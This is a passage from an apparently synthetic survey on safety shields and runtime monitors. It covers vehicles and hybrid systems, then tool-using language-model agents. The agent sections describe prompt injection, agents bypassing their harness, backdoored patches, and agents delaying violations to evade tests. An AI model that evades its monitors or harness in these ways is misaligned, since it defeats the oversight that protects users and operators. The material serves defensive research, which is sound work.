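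These comparisons are approximate because the researchers chose the grid sizes by eye to make the old and new shields look similar. The new, simpler shield didn't make the agents worse. An agent that learned in the original coordinates needed 37.6 hits per run with the old shield and 36.6 with the new one.

Both examples rely on a quantity that the motion leaves unchanged. The researchers knew of no useful one for a pole balanced on a cart, so they estimated suitable coordinates from a bounded computation. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, running the fixed-point computation to the end removed every cell, so they stopped it after three rounds instead. The result guarantees safety for only three steps, but it showed the rough shape of the boundary between the permitted actions. They fitted a curve to this shape and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to the curve. In these coordinates,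 a grid of 400 cells was enough for a full shield, compared with 900 in the original ones. The reduction is small, and the researchers still had to design the new coordinates by hand.

### Unequal cells and compact storage

A fine grid also uses a lot of memory, which can be scarce on a robot's control chip. Neighbouring cells usually permit the same actions, so most of the table is redundant. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that builds a shield from a grid and then merges these neighbours into larger boxes. It stores the boxes as a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the velocity below −4?" that leads to the list of permitted actions. The merged shield permits exactly the same actions as the original.

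| System | Cells | Boxes after merging | Time to build | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk against the clock | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Half of the ball's cells describe a ball that has already stopped, so the figure for the ball is less impressive than it looks. Merging saves memory but not computing time, because the program first has to build the full grid. To save both, the program has to use unequal cells from the start. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes earlier methods that do this by combining grids of different coarseness. The program can also use energy coordinates. With these, it needed 5 s and 1,300 cells for the ball,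 and it merged the cells into 79 boxes.

*UPPAAL COSHY* accepts a wide range of models, but its sampling is less thorough than in the 2023 study. It draws outcomes at random, up to 20 times per sample point in these tests, instead of assuming the worst one, so it can miss rare outcomes. None of the 10,000 test runs was unsafe, but the probability of an unsafe run could still be as high as about 5 in 10,000.

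Users also have to decide how to treat states outside the grid, because a fast ball can leave the range of velocities the grid covers. If they declare these states unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast. If they declare them safe, the shield permits more actions but no longer checks what happens outside the grid.

### When the agent can choose from infinitely many actions

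So far the agent has had a short list of actions, but a real driver can brake at any strength from zero to full. Most grid methods divide the actions as well as the states. Corsi and colleagues' robot, for example, has five speeds and 17 rates of turning, for a total of 85 combinations. When the shield blocks an action, it substitutes the closest permitted combination. Checking two neighbouring combinations doesn't establish whether the values between them are safe, so the agent can't use those values without losing the guarantee.

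In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) let each abstract action stand for a range of real ones. The vehicle's grid, for example, could treat all braking between 4 and 5 m/s² as one action. After half a second, the outcomes differ by up to 12.5 cm in position and 0.5 m/s in speed, and the cell must lead to every cell that any of them reaches. If the shield permits the action, the agent can choose any value in the range, such as the one that uses the least energy. A wider range gives the agent more choice but leads to more cells, which makes the shield more cautious. In the researchers' experiments, performance improved but the guaranteed probability of success fell slightly.

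Formulas can replace the grid. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) wrote the safety rules for a small robot as conditions on real numbers, such as "if an obstacle on this side is closer than the threshold, don't turn right". A solver proves in advance that at least one action satisfies all the rules in every situation. While the robot drives, the shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that breaks a rule with the closest action that satisfies them all.

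The proof revealed problems that testing had missed. The researchers had added a rule against repeating an action in the same place to stop the robot from going back and forth. With one version of this rule, the robot never ran out of permitted actions in 500 test runs, but the solver showed that it could.

Without a shield, the trained agents collided in 1% to 4% of runs, and an agent that couldn't sense obstacles collided in 78%. With the collision rules, none of them collided, and the agent that couldn't sense obstacles reached its goal in 40% of runs, up from 22%. With the rule against repetition and the choice of the closest safe action, this rose to 69%, but about 1% of runs ended in a collision because an obstacle lay between the robot's distance sensors.

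These rules cover only the next step, which is enough for this robot because it turns and moves by a set amount at each step and carries no momentum from one step to the next. For the vehicle, the rules would have to include the stopping distance. The researchers also list the time needed to compute a safe alternative as an open problem.

If the permitted actions form a simple convex shape, such as a box or a polygon, the agent can learn to choose only from within it. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) describes three ways to do this. The agent is then also safe during training, provided every action in the shape has been proved safe.

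## What cannot be predicted in continuous space and time

Dividing space into a grid of cells turns continuous motion into a finite problem, but the vehicle still moves continuously within each cell and between decisions. Predictions of this motion can fail for four reasons: the checks are too far apart, small errors grow, no algorithm exists for the question, or the equations are wrong. Fixing one of these problems rarely helps with the others.

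### Between two checks

In the wall example, a step counts as unsafe if the vehicle touches the wall at any moment during it. Many simulators allow only a weaker test, because they compute no states between the ends of a step. Suppose a vehicle 4 m long drives at 20 m/s towards a closed barrier that is 10 cm thick and 44 m away. With one state every 0.5 s, the simulator puts the front of the vehicle at 40 m, which is 4 m short of the barrier, and then at 50 m, when the rear is almost 2 m past the barrier. The labelling function marks both states as safe, so the monitor accepts a path straight through the barrier, and looking further ahead would not reveal the mistake.

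A safety margin fixes the test if the vehicle's speed has a known limit v. When states are computed Δt apart, every moment is within Δt/2 of a computed state, and the vehicle travels at most vΔt/2 in that time. If it touches an obstacle at any moment, it is within vΔt/2 of that obstacle in the nearest computed state. The test therefore catches every collision if it marks all states within that distance of an obstacle as unsafe. In the example, the margin is 20 × 0.5 / 2 = 5 m, so the state 4 m short of the barrier fails the test.

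A margin of 5 m on every side would also rule out any lane narrower than about 12 m. Computing a state every 0.05 s reduces the margin to 50 cm and requires ten times as many states, but the number of decisions stays the same, so the search has no more branches.

A proof about the equations of motion can cover the whole interval without computing any states. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, a 2018 overview of proofs for software that controls physical machines, give the example of a car that decides at least every T seconds whether to accelerate at A or brake at B. A disturbance, such as a slope, can change its acceleration by up to D. The car may accelerate only if

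distance to obstacle > vT + (A + D)T²/2 + (v + (A + D)T)² / (2(B − D))

where v is now the current speed. The first two terms give the farthest the car can travel before its next decision. The last is its stopping distance from the highest speed it can have reached by then, with the disturbance weakening the brakes. At 20 m/s with T = 0.5 s, B = 5 m/s² and neither acceleration nor disturbance, the right-hand side is 50 m, the limit from the first section. With A = 2 and D = 0.5 m/s² it is 60.5 m.

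### How fast errors grow

No sensor measures a state exactly, and the prediction starts from the measured state. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x), and f has a Lipschitz constant L, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. Let r(t) be the distance at time t between the real path and a predicted path that started ε away from it. This distance grows no faster than the two rates of change differ, so its own rate of change r′ satisfies

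r′ ≤ L·r

The product r(t)·e^(−Lt) therefore never increases, because its derivative is (r′ − L·r)·e^(−Lt), which is at most 0. Since the product starts at ε, the error after time T is

r(T) ≤ ε·e^(LT)

If L is 1 per second, the error can grow by a factor of up to e⁵ ≈ 148 in five seconds. An initial error of 1 cm can therefore reach about 1.5 m after five seconds and 220 m after ten. Better sensors extend the prediction horizon only slightly, because halving the initial error adds ln 2 / L, or about 0.7 s.

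If the equations are off by up to η, the bound gains a second term, η(e^(LT) − 1)/L. With the same L, an error of 1 cm/s in the equations adds another 1.5 m to the bound after five seconds.

These bounds on error growth are worst cases. At a known constant speed, an error in position doesn't grow, and a controller that steers back to a planned path makes errors shrink. But unstable systems come close to the bound. For example, when a 1 m pole with its weight at the tip begins to topple, its lean grows about 23-fold per second.

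Other agents add uncertainty that no sensor can remove. If a lorry driving at 20 m/s can brake at 5 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², its possible positions span 3.5 m after one second and 56 m after four. A monitor can narrow this range by estimating what the other agent intends to do. Sankaranarayanan's lecture slides, *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, compare two ways of predicting where drones and other robots will go. The first infers the current control inputs from the recent path and extends them several seconds ahead, with results shown at 4 and 6 s on recorded flights over Colorado. The second chooses among a fixed list of intentions, such as reaching a certain place while avoiding a mountain. It is more accurate over longer horizons, but it uses a simplified model of the robot's motion and a restrictive language for intentions.

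### Enclosing everything that could happen

A monitor that must not miss a danger needs the whole reachable set rather than a best guess. Exact reachable sets tend to have irregular shapes, so programs enclose them in simple ones. A program might start with a box around the measured state, compute where the states in the box can go in one step, and draw a new box around the result. If each box contains every state reachable from the previous box in one step, and the boxes also cover the motion between steps, the monitor will not miss any danger within the horizon.

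The boxes can grow even when the real set does not. Suppose the motion rotates every state by 45° about a fixed point at each step, and the initial set is an upright square 1 m wide. After one step the real set is a tilted square, and the upright box around it is about 1.4 m wide. The next step rotates this whole box, including corners that no real state occupies, so the new box is 2 m wide. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, still 1 m wide, but the box is 16 m wide. An obstacle inside the box but outside the real set then causes a false alarm.

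A shape that turns with the motion avoids this problem, but nonlinear motion also bends sets into forms that simple shapes can't match. Whether a prediction is usable can therefore depend on the method of enclosure. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, describe a system of only three equations on which their tool did not finish in reasonable time because the enclosures grew too large. Another tool, Flow*, enclosed the same system tightly.

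Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues use enclosures to verify automated vehicles while they drive. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Enclose all positions that other road users could reach, given the limits of their vehicles and the traffic rules.
2. Take the next short section of the planned route and look for a fail-safe manoeuvre that begins at its end. The section and the manoeuvre must both avoid the enclosures, and the manoeuvre must end in a safe state, such as a standstill in a permitted place.
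3. If the search succeeds before the vehicle reaches the end of the section it has already verified, approve the new section.
4. Otherwise, carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre found in the previous cycle.

This is the backup principle of model predictive shielding, applied to sets instead of single predicted paths. It works even though the sets grow, because the predictions have to last only until the vehicle has stopped, and often only one edge of a set matters. For a vehicle behind the lorry, that edge is where the lorry brakes as hard as it can. If both vehicles drive at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and the rear one responds within 0.5 s, a gap of 10 m is enough. The lorry could also be 56 m further on after four seconds, but that does not change the gap needed.

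The traffic rules in step 1 keep the enclosures small, for instance by assuming that oncoming cars will not swerve into the vehicle's lane. The guarantee is therefore only that the vehicle does not cause a collision, and a driver who breaks the rules can still hit it. The monitor can stop relying on a rule once it detects a violation, but by then it may be too late to avoid a collision.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

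Enclosures give only approximate answers to the reachability question. For many kinds of hybrid system, the question is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. The usual model of a hybrid system is a *hybrid automaton*, which has a finite number of modes, a law for how its variables change in each mode, and conditions for switching between modes.

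*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows when an algorithm can decide whether a hybrid automaton ever reaches an unsafe state. The paper covers automata in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed range. For example, the water level in a tank may fall at 2 to 4 cm/s in one mode and rise at 1 to 3 cm/s in another. The problem is decidable if no rule compares one variable with another and a variable gets a new value whenever its range of rates changes. Without the second condition, the problem is undecidable, even if all variables are ordinary clocks except for one stopwatch, a clock that can pause.

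The proof builds an automaton that imitates a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can still run any program. In the stopwatch version, a clock reading of 2^(1−n) represents the number n, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Halving the reading adds one to the counter, and doubling it subtracts one. The automaton reaches its target mode if and only if the program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The clocks never exceed a fixed limit. As Henzinger and colleagues point out, the proof relies on the density of the real numbers, not their infinite extent, so confining the system to a small space doesn't make the problem decidable.

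The vehicle also violates the second condition, because braking changes its acceleration without resetting its speed. A short calculation still determines whether it can stop. Undecidability means that no single method works for every system in a class, but it doesn't determine how hard any particular system is to analyze.

A monitor looks only a few seconds ahead, but a time limit alone does not make reachability decidable. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) proves this, using the fact that infinitely many switches can fit into one second. An idealised ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at every bounce, for example, bounces infinitely many times in a finite time, because its bounces shorten by a constant ratio. One automaton in the proof switches at times 0, 3/4, 15/16, 63/64 and so on, so it completes any computation within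 one time unit, however many steps the computation has. Reachability within a time limit is undecidable if variables can both rise and fall, or if rules can compare variables, even when every variable rises at a constant rate.

Without either of these features, the time limit does help. Brihaye and colleagues show that if such an automaton can reach a mode within the limit, it can do so with a bounded number of switches, so an algorithm can decide whether the mode is reachable by solving a formula. This result covers automata with stopwatches, for which reachability is undecidable without a time limit. But adding procedures that can call themselves, as software often does, can make the problem undecidable again. *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata* (2014) proves this for recursive automata with five or more clocks.

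A monitor that searches a finite abstraction limits its lookahead by number of steps rather than by time. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many paths of H steps, so the search always ends with a correct answer about the abstraction. Building the abstraction doesn't require an answer to the undecidable question, because an over-approximation may include steps that the real system can't take. These extra steps can cause false alarms, and no general method can remove them all. For similar reasons, no algorithm can compute, for every hybrid system, a shield that permits every safe action. Könighofer and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem. One is to restrict the shield to simpler systems, such as those in which switches depend only on clocks, and the other is to accept a shield that also forbids some safe actions.

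### Accepting a small error

A limit on the number of switches may still not be enough if the equations contain functions such as the sine. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas with sines can express equations about whole numbers, and no algorithm can solve all of those. Even if the variables are bounded, a computer may be unable to tell whether a vehicle is touching a wall. It can calculate the distance between them to as many decimal places as necessary, but if the distance is exactly zero, no finite number of decimal places can prove it.

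Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by asking a slightly different question. Their method gives one of two answers:

- "Safe" means that the system can't reach an unsafe state within the given limits.
- "δ-unsafe" means that it could reach one if the formulas that describe it changed by at most δ.

Suppose, to simplify, that a change of δ moves the vehicle's stopping point by at most 1 cm. A vehicle that would hit the wall must get the answer "δ-unsafe", and one that would stop 5 m short must get "safe". For a vehicle that would stop 5 mm short, the algorithm can correctly give either answer, so it never has to determine whether two numbers are exactly equal. It misses no dangers in the model and raises false alarms only for systems that a change of δ would make unsafe. Gao and colleagues argue that such systems should count as unsafe because real machines always face small disturbances.

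The theorem requires a bounded state space, a maximum number of switches and a maximum time in each mode. It limits how much the formulas can change but not how much the path changes as a result, so over a long horizon the effect on the path can grow as quickly as a measurement error.

In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On a desktop computer in 2014, the method took these times:

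| System | Switches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1 | 2.4 s |
| Quadcopter | 3 | 2.8 s and 13.8 s for two questions |
| Ball with air drag | 10 | 8.1 s |
| Ball with air drag | 20 | 39.2 s |
| Heart muscle, eight modes | 23 | 135 s |
| Cancer treatment | 2 | 346 s and 363 s for two values of δ |

All of these would be too slow for a vehicle that decides every 0.5 s, so the method suits verification in advance better than monitoring.

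### When the equations are wrong

The predictions in this section are only as accurate as their equations. Fulton and Platzer describe monitors that also check whether the equations still fit. An engineer writes a model of the controller and the physics, and proves it safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The program ModelPlex then derives two formulas from the model, each with a proof that it is correct. The *controller monitor* tests whether a proposed action meets the conditions of the safety proof, such as the minimum distance for accelerating. The *model monitor* tests whether the change from the last observed state to the current one is consistent with the equations.

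On the wet road, for example, the brakes achieve 3 m/s² instead of 5. If the model allows a disturbance of 0.5 m/s², half a second of full braking should reduce the speed from 20 m/s to between 17.25 and 17.75 m/s. The real speed is 18.5 m/s, so the model monitor reports a mismatch, but only at the first check after the brakes go on.

A training method called Justified Speculative Control uses both monitors. While the model fits, the agent can choose only among actions that the controller monitor accepts. As long as the differential equations are accurate, the agent provably never enters an unsafe state. Once the model monitor reports a mismatch, the method lets the agent choose any action, because a proof about a different system no longer shows which actions are safe. But the agent then loses its protection when something unexpected happens, even though braking, for example, is still the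 best response on a wet road. A refined version rewards the agent for bringing the observations back into line with the model. In experiments, the agent quickly returned to situations the model covered, but there is no guarantee that it will.

Fulton and Platzer's next method, µ-learning, starts with several models instead of one. It discards each model that the observations contradict and enforces the controller monitors of all the others. Suppose the models assume braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road, 3 m/s² on a wet one and 1 m/s² on ice. At first the vehicle has to satisfy the ice model's monitor, so it can hold 20 m/s only if it is at least 210 m from the wall. If it then brakes briefly and measures 3 m/s², only the wet-road model is left, and the minimum distance falls to 77 m. The vehicle is safe only if one of the models is right, and a road that turns icy later would need a new measurement.

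A list of models works poorly for quantities that can take any value and that sensors measure with noise. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent, 2025) instead proves a safety condition that contains unknown quantities. While the agent runs, statistical rules compute bounds on these quantities from the data, and the shield permits more actions as the bounds narrow. If a vehicle's braking deceleration is known only to be between 2 and 6 m/s², the shield lets it hold its speed only when it is at least 110 m from the wall. Once the data narrow the range to between 2.8 and 3.2 m/s², 81 m is enough. The guarantee becomes probabilistic, since noisy data can occasionally produce bounds that exclude the true value.

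### Does undecidability rule out safe general AI?

Some researchers use undecidability to argue that nobody can ever certify a general AI system as safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases this argument on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The paper extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code, where no general algorithm can determine whether a safe system's next version will also be safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, but calls measures such as shields and bounded planning horizons "mandatory structural sacrifices".

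Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It passed all tests, which ran for up to a million steps, but they don't settle whether it is safe. If a program breaks a "never" rule, running it for long enough will prove this, but no method can prove the safety of every safe program. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) likewise concludes that passing every test so far does not establish that a system is safe.

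With a limit of T steps, every such question becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper (the program that approves or rejects other programs) can run a program for T steps and check what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so the verdict is wrong if it arrives before the T steps are up.

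Programs that run safely for many steps before a violation are rare among random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is only weak evidence that code written by a capable agent is safe, since the agent might delay a violation on purpose.

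The stronger reply is that a shield can keep the vehicle safe without judging the agent's program. Suppose the agent searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and drives at the wall if it finds one. Nobody currently knows whether it ever will. A shield that permits an action only if the vehicle could still brake in time afterwards prevents a collision with the wall either way, for an unlimited time, provided the model of the brakes is right. The proof covers every action the agent might propose, so it holds however the agent chooses and even if its code changes, as long as the agent can't alter the shield, the shield's sensors or its control of the brakes.

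This also answers another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems, which concerns verifiers that examine a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. A system can behave well on all of those inputs and badly on the rest. A run-time monitor doesn't have to choose its inputs in advance, because it checks each action in the situation that arises.

A checker that has to approve code before it runs can't avoid the problem in this way, but it can reject whatever it fails to prove safe, as the Linux kernel does with small extension programs. This approach also rejects some safe programs, and can reject many. In Pérez-Acle's tests on complete sets of small finite models, a simple rule that accepted only models without the forbidden operation never accepted an unsafe one. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

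The impossibility theorems therefore rule out an algorithm that can judge every program, but they do not rule out a guarantee that a particular system will never enter a particular set of states. Such a guarantee requires a labelling function and a sound model of the surroundings. Both exist for a vehicle that must avoid a wall. For an AI system that can write software, send messages and persuade people, nobody has a labelling function that covers every serious harm or a model that predicts every consequence of an action. Proving that the question is decidable would not provide either one.

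## Lookahead monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through its *harness*, the program around the model that turns some of the model's text into actions. These actions can be tool calls that delete a file or send an email, clicks on a screen, or the steps of a household robot. Monitors for these agents have only a partial labelling function and a partial model of the environment.

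The vehicle's state was two numbers, whereas an office assistant's state includes its mailbox, its files and the web pages it has opened. Whether that state is safe often depends on what the text in it means. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, which is called *prompt injection*. The agent's next action then depends on text written by strangers, which makes the own-plan test unreliable. An Atari agent chooses among 18 actions, but the arguments of a tool call can be any text, so no search can try every continuation.

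The problem is easier in one respect, because refusing a tool call usually leaves everything as it was, so refusal often works as a backup policy. The agent can also wait several seconds for a verdict. But a harmful call may be impossible to undo, and the harm can take a while to appear. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's Python version to get a project running. The change looks harmless, but it breaks the package manager and other services that need the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

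### Checking one tool call ahead

One design ignores most of the text and tracks only the facts that the rules depend on, such as which files are confidential. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give its basic form, which computer security calls a *reference monitor*:

1. The agent proposes a tool call t in state s.
2. The monitor holds the call back and computes the state s′ that it would lead to.
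3. A policy marks s′ as allowed or blocked.
4. If s′ is allowed, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. Otherwise the monitor discards s′ and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

This is bounded lookahead with H = 1. One step is enough to catch any violation that occurs as soon as a call runs, provided the state includes the relevant history. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it. The monitor adds the proposed cancellation to the record of calls and looks for an earlier check of the same reservation.

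Looking one step ahead isn't enough for a rule that requires a later action, such as another of the rules, which requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Writing the file breaks no rule, and the monitor can't make the agent read it afterwards. He and colleagues therefore have the agent write a plan first, and a program tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. The monitor then checks each call as the agent carries out the plan. If it blocks a call, the plan shows the remaining ways to finish.

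In 207 tasks with four language models, no run with the monitor broke a rule, while the other methods kept at most 93% of runs free of violations. The design guarantees this result because the researchers measured violations against the same rules the monitor enforces. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The effect on completed work is more informative. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini completed 50% of tasks without violations using verified plans alone, and 60% with the monitor added. The cost per task was about four times that of the unguarded agent.

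Sometimes the facts a monitor relies on are uncertain. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing confidential information and another a 25% chance. The agent wants to send text based on both to an outside service. A monitor that applies a 50% cutoff to each message treats both as harmless. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper limit that holds however the facts are correlated, and compare it with a single threshold for the whole run. They assume that an attacker can't make the classifier fail more often, which is hard to ensure when the attacker writes some of the text.

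### The Petri-net harness

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, look much further ahead by doing the search in advance. Their harness records the state as a *Petri net*, in which places hold marks. Each action, called a transition, removes marks from some places and adds marks to others, and can occur only if the marks it needs are present.

Take an agent that patches software, tests the patch, obtains a human's approval and deploys it. The approval puts a mark in a place, and the deployment removes it, so at any time

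unused approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments ≥ 0

Planted instructions can't make the agent use an approval twice, however persuasive they are. The mark can also include a fingerprint of the approved file, so the agent can't use the approval for another file.

The harness executes a call only if it can match the call to a transition, a separate validator accepts the arguments, the necessary marks are present and a *supervisor* permits the transition. The designer lists the forbidden *markings*, or distributions of marks, and the events that the harness can't refuse, such as tool results, human decisions and incidents. The supervisor permits a transition only if no series of such events could then lead to a forbidden marking or make the task impossible to finish. A program computes the supervisor beforehand, much like the set W in the section on backup plans, so this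 guarantee isn't limited to a fixed number of steps.

In the deployment example, no release may go live while an incident has frozen releases. In the first version of the process, once a rollout started, it completed by itself, even if an incident froze releases in the meantime. The supervisor therefore blocked every rollout, and the agent could never deploy. No supervisor could have fixed this, because the fault was in the deployment process. Gu and Zhu split the rollout into a preparation step and a publishing step that the harness can still refuse. With this change, 30 of the 32 reachable markings were safe and the agent could deploy.

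Gu and Zhu also examined how refusals add to the number of language-model calls. A refused agent usually tries again, and each attempt takes another call. Suppose the agent can go straight to its goal or through a side room, which it tries to enter with probability a. The room is safe, but once inside, the agent proposes a forbidden action with probability b at each attempt. A supervisor that lets it enter needs 1 + a/(1 − b) model calls on average, while a stricter one that refuses entry needs 1/(1 − a). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, that is 51 calls against 2. A supervisor that blocks as little as possible at each step can therefore block far more over a whole run. Gu and Zhu show how to find the supervisor with the fewest expected calls from an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. A wrong estimate wastes calls but doesn't affect safety.

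All this is proved for the net, and the running system is safe only if the net matches it. Gu and Zhu give five ways in which the match can fail, each of which is enough to make the system unsafe:

- The net starts with an approval that no human gave.
- The harness mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the test copy.
- The designer's list of forbidden markings omits those in which a password has leaked.
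- The agent contacts the deployment service directly from a command line, bypassing the harness.
- An incident freezes releases, but nobody reports it to the harness.

Some of these have practical remedies. Isolating the agent and keeping the passwords for its tools out of its reach prevents the bypass. The harness can check whether a freeze is in force before it admits a release. If the harness observes an event that the net doesn't allow, it stops admitting calls and alerts a human, but an event it never observes can't trigger this. If the designer forgot to specify a forbidden marking, nothing at run time reveals the omission.

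The guarantee also doesn't cover the contents of a permitted call. An approved patch can contain a backdoor, and a permitted email can include a secret. The validator is meant to catch these, but Gu and Zhu don't analyse how well a validator can do so.

### Predicting consequences with a language model

A language model can judge content that a net leaves out. Chen and colleagues' monitor, SafePred, uses one as a world model for agents that operate a computer:

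1. Beforehand, a language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general rule against straying from the task.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives the action, a description of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. It describes in words how the screen will change next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can remove.
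4. It lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise it receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The long-term forecast has no definite horizon. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate the steps in between, because errors build up and an attacker can change the screen at any point.

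They tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks, and WASP of web tasks with planted instructions. HarmonyGuard is a monitor that judges only the current action, and in these tests it used the same language model as SafePred. The figures are percentages of tasks:

| Monitor | OS-Harm, rules obeyed | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, rules obeyed | WASP, completed |
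|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

Most of this improvement concerns immediate dangers. The published percentages are consistent with 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks. The agent obeyed the rules in 41 of these without a monitor and in all 44 with SafePred. The 35% completion rate that the paper gives for these tasks is actually the rate for all of OS-Harm. The other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred, compared with 10 without a monitor. The evidence of a benefit for delayed harm, which is the reason for using prediction, therefore comes from only a few tasks.

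A call to a large language model also takes time. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use a small recurrent network instead, which takes about 25 ms per check:

1. A language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. The network combines these with its running summary of the earlier steps.
2. From this it predicts the latent state after the action.
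3. It computes two scores from the prediction. One estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the other whether the run is heading towards a hazard.
4. It averages the second score over time, so that weak signs can add up, and combines the result with the first score.
5. It blocks the action if the first score is too high, and puts the action on hold if the combined score is too high.

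DreamGuard predicts only one step ahead, but its training labels also reflect hazards further away. A hazardous action is labelled 1, and the labels of the actions before it decrease with their distance from it. The threshold for holding an action comes from safe runs. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the program records the highest combined score in each run and uses the 95th smallest of these as the threshold. A new safe run from the same source then has at most a 5% probability of triggering a hold.

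Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk accumulates gradually. On new SafetyDrift runs, it detected 96.3% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. These percentages are consistent with 27 runs of each kind and one false alarm, so the real false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%. On AgentDojo, which tests resistance to planted instructions, it detected 76.9% with a 29.4% false-alarm rate, because the thresholds no longer suited the data. SafePred did much worse in the same comparison. On SafetyDrift it detected 37.0% with a 44.4% false-alarm rate, and each check took between 7 and 19 s across the four collections. But the comparison used recorded runs, so SafePred's advice could not help the agent.

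*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places the monitor on the server that supplies the agent's tools. The monitor predicts the state after each call and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. It also removes from the agent's next tool list any tool that would be dangerous in the predicted state. For example, an agent that can't switch off the firewall may open a single port instead. In the paper's theory, a state is unsafe only if every action is certain to lead to failure, so a state in which every action has an even chance of failure doesn't count as unsafe. The paper's claim that every state that isn't unsafe offers a completely safe action holds only if each action has a single possible result.

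*SeerGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for phone-operating agents. The monitor first screens the user's instruction for malicious requests, then uses a world model to forecast what each tap would do.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to summarise what is likely to happen, then judge from the run so far and this summary whether the agent should continue. Training rewards a summary for matching what really happened and for leading to the right verdict. The model is trained on about 75,000 examples from simulated runs, labelled by another language model. On four benchmarks, the average rate of successful attacks or unsafe outcomes was 7.1% with this monitor, 23.0% with the six alternatives and 39.7% with no monitor. On AgentDojo, the only benchmark where the researchers also measured ordinary work, the agent completed as many harmless tasks with the monitor as without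 it.

### Testing whether predictions help

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked without predictions. In the second, it could query a world model about an action but was free to ignore the prediction. In the third, a gate checked actions before they took effect and returned risky ones for revision, as SafePred does. The same language model served as both agent and world model.

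The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which scores from 0 to 100 how well an agent respects limits on tools, files and the flow of information. The household tasks came from IS-Bench. The last column gives the percentage of household runs that were confirmed to be both successful and safe:

| Model | Prediction | Digital, safety | Digital, completion | Household, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
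| Qwen3.5-27B | none | 76.81 | 83.63 | 22.98 |
| | advisory | 73.40 | 84.42 | 24.22 |
| | enforced | 85.10 | 82.41 | 22.36 |
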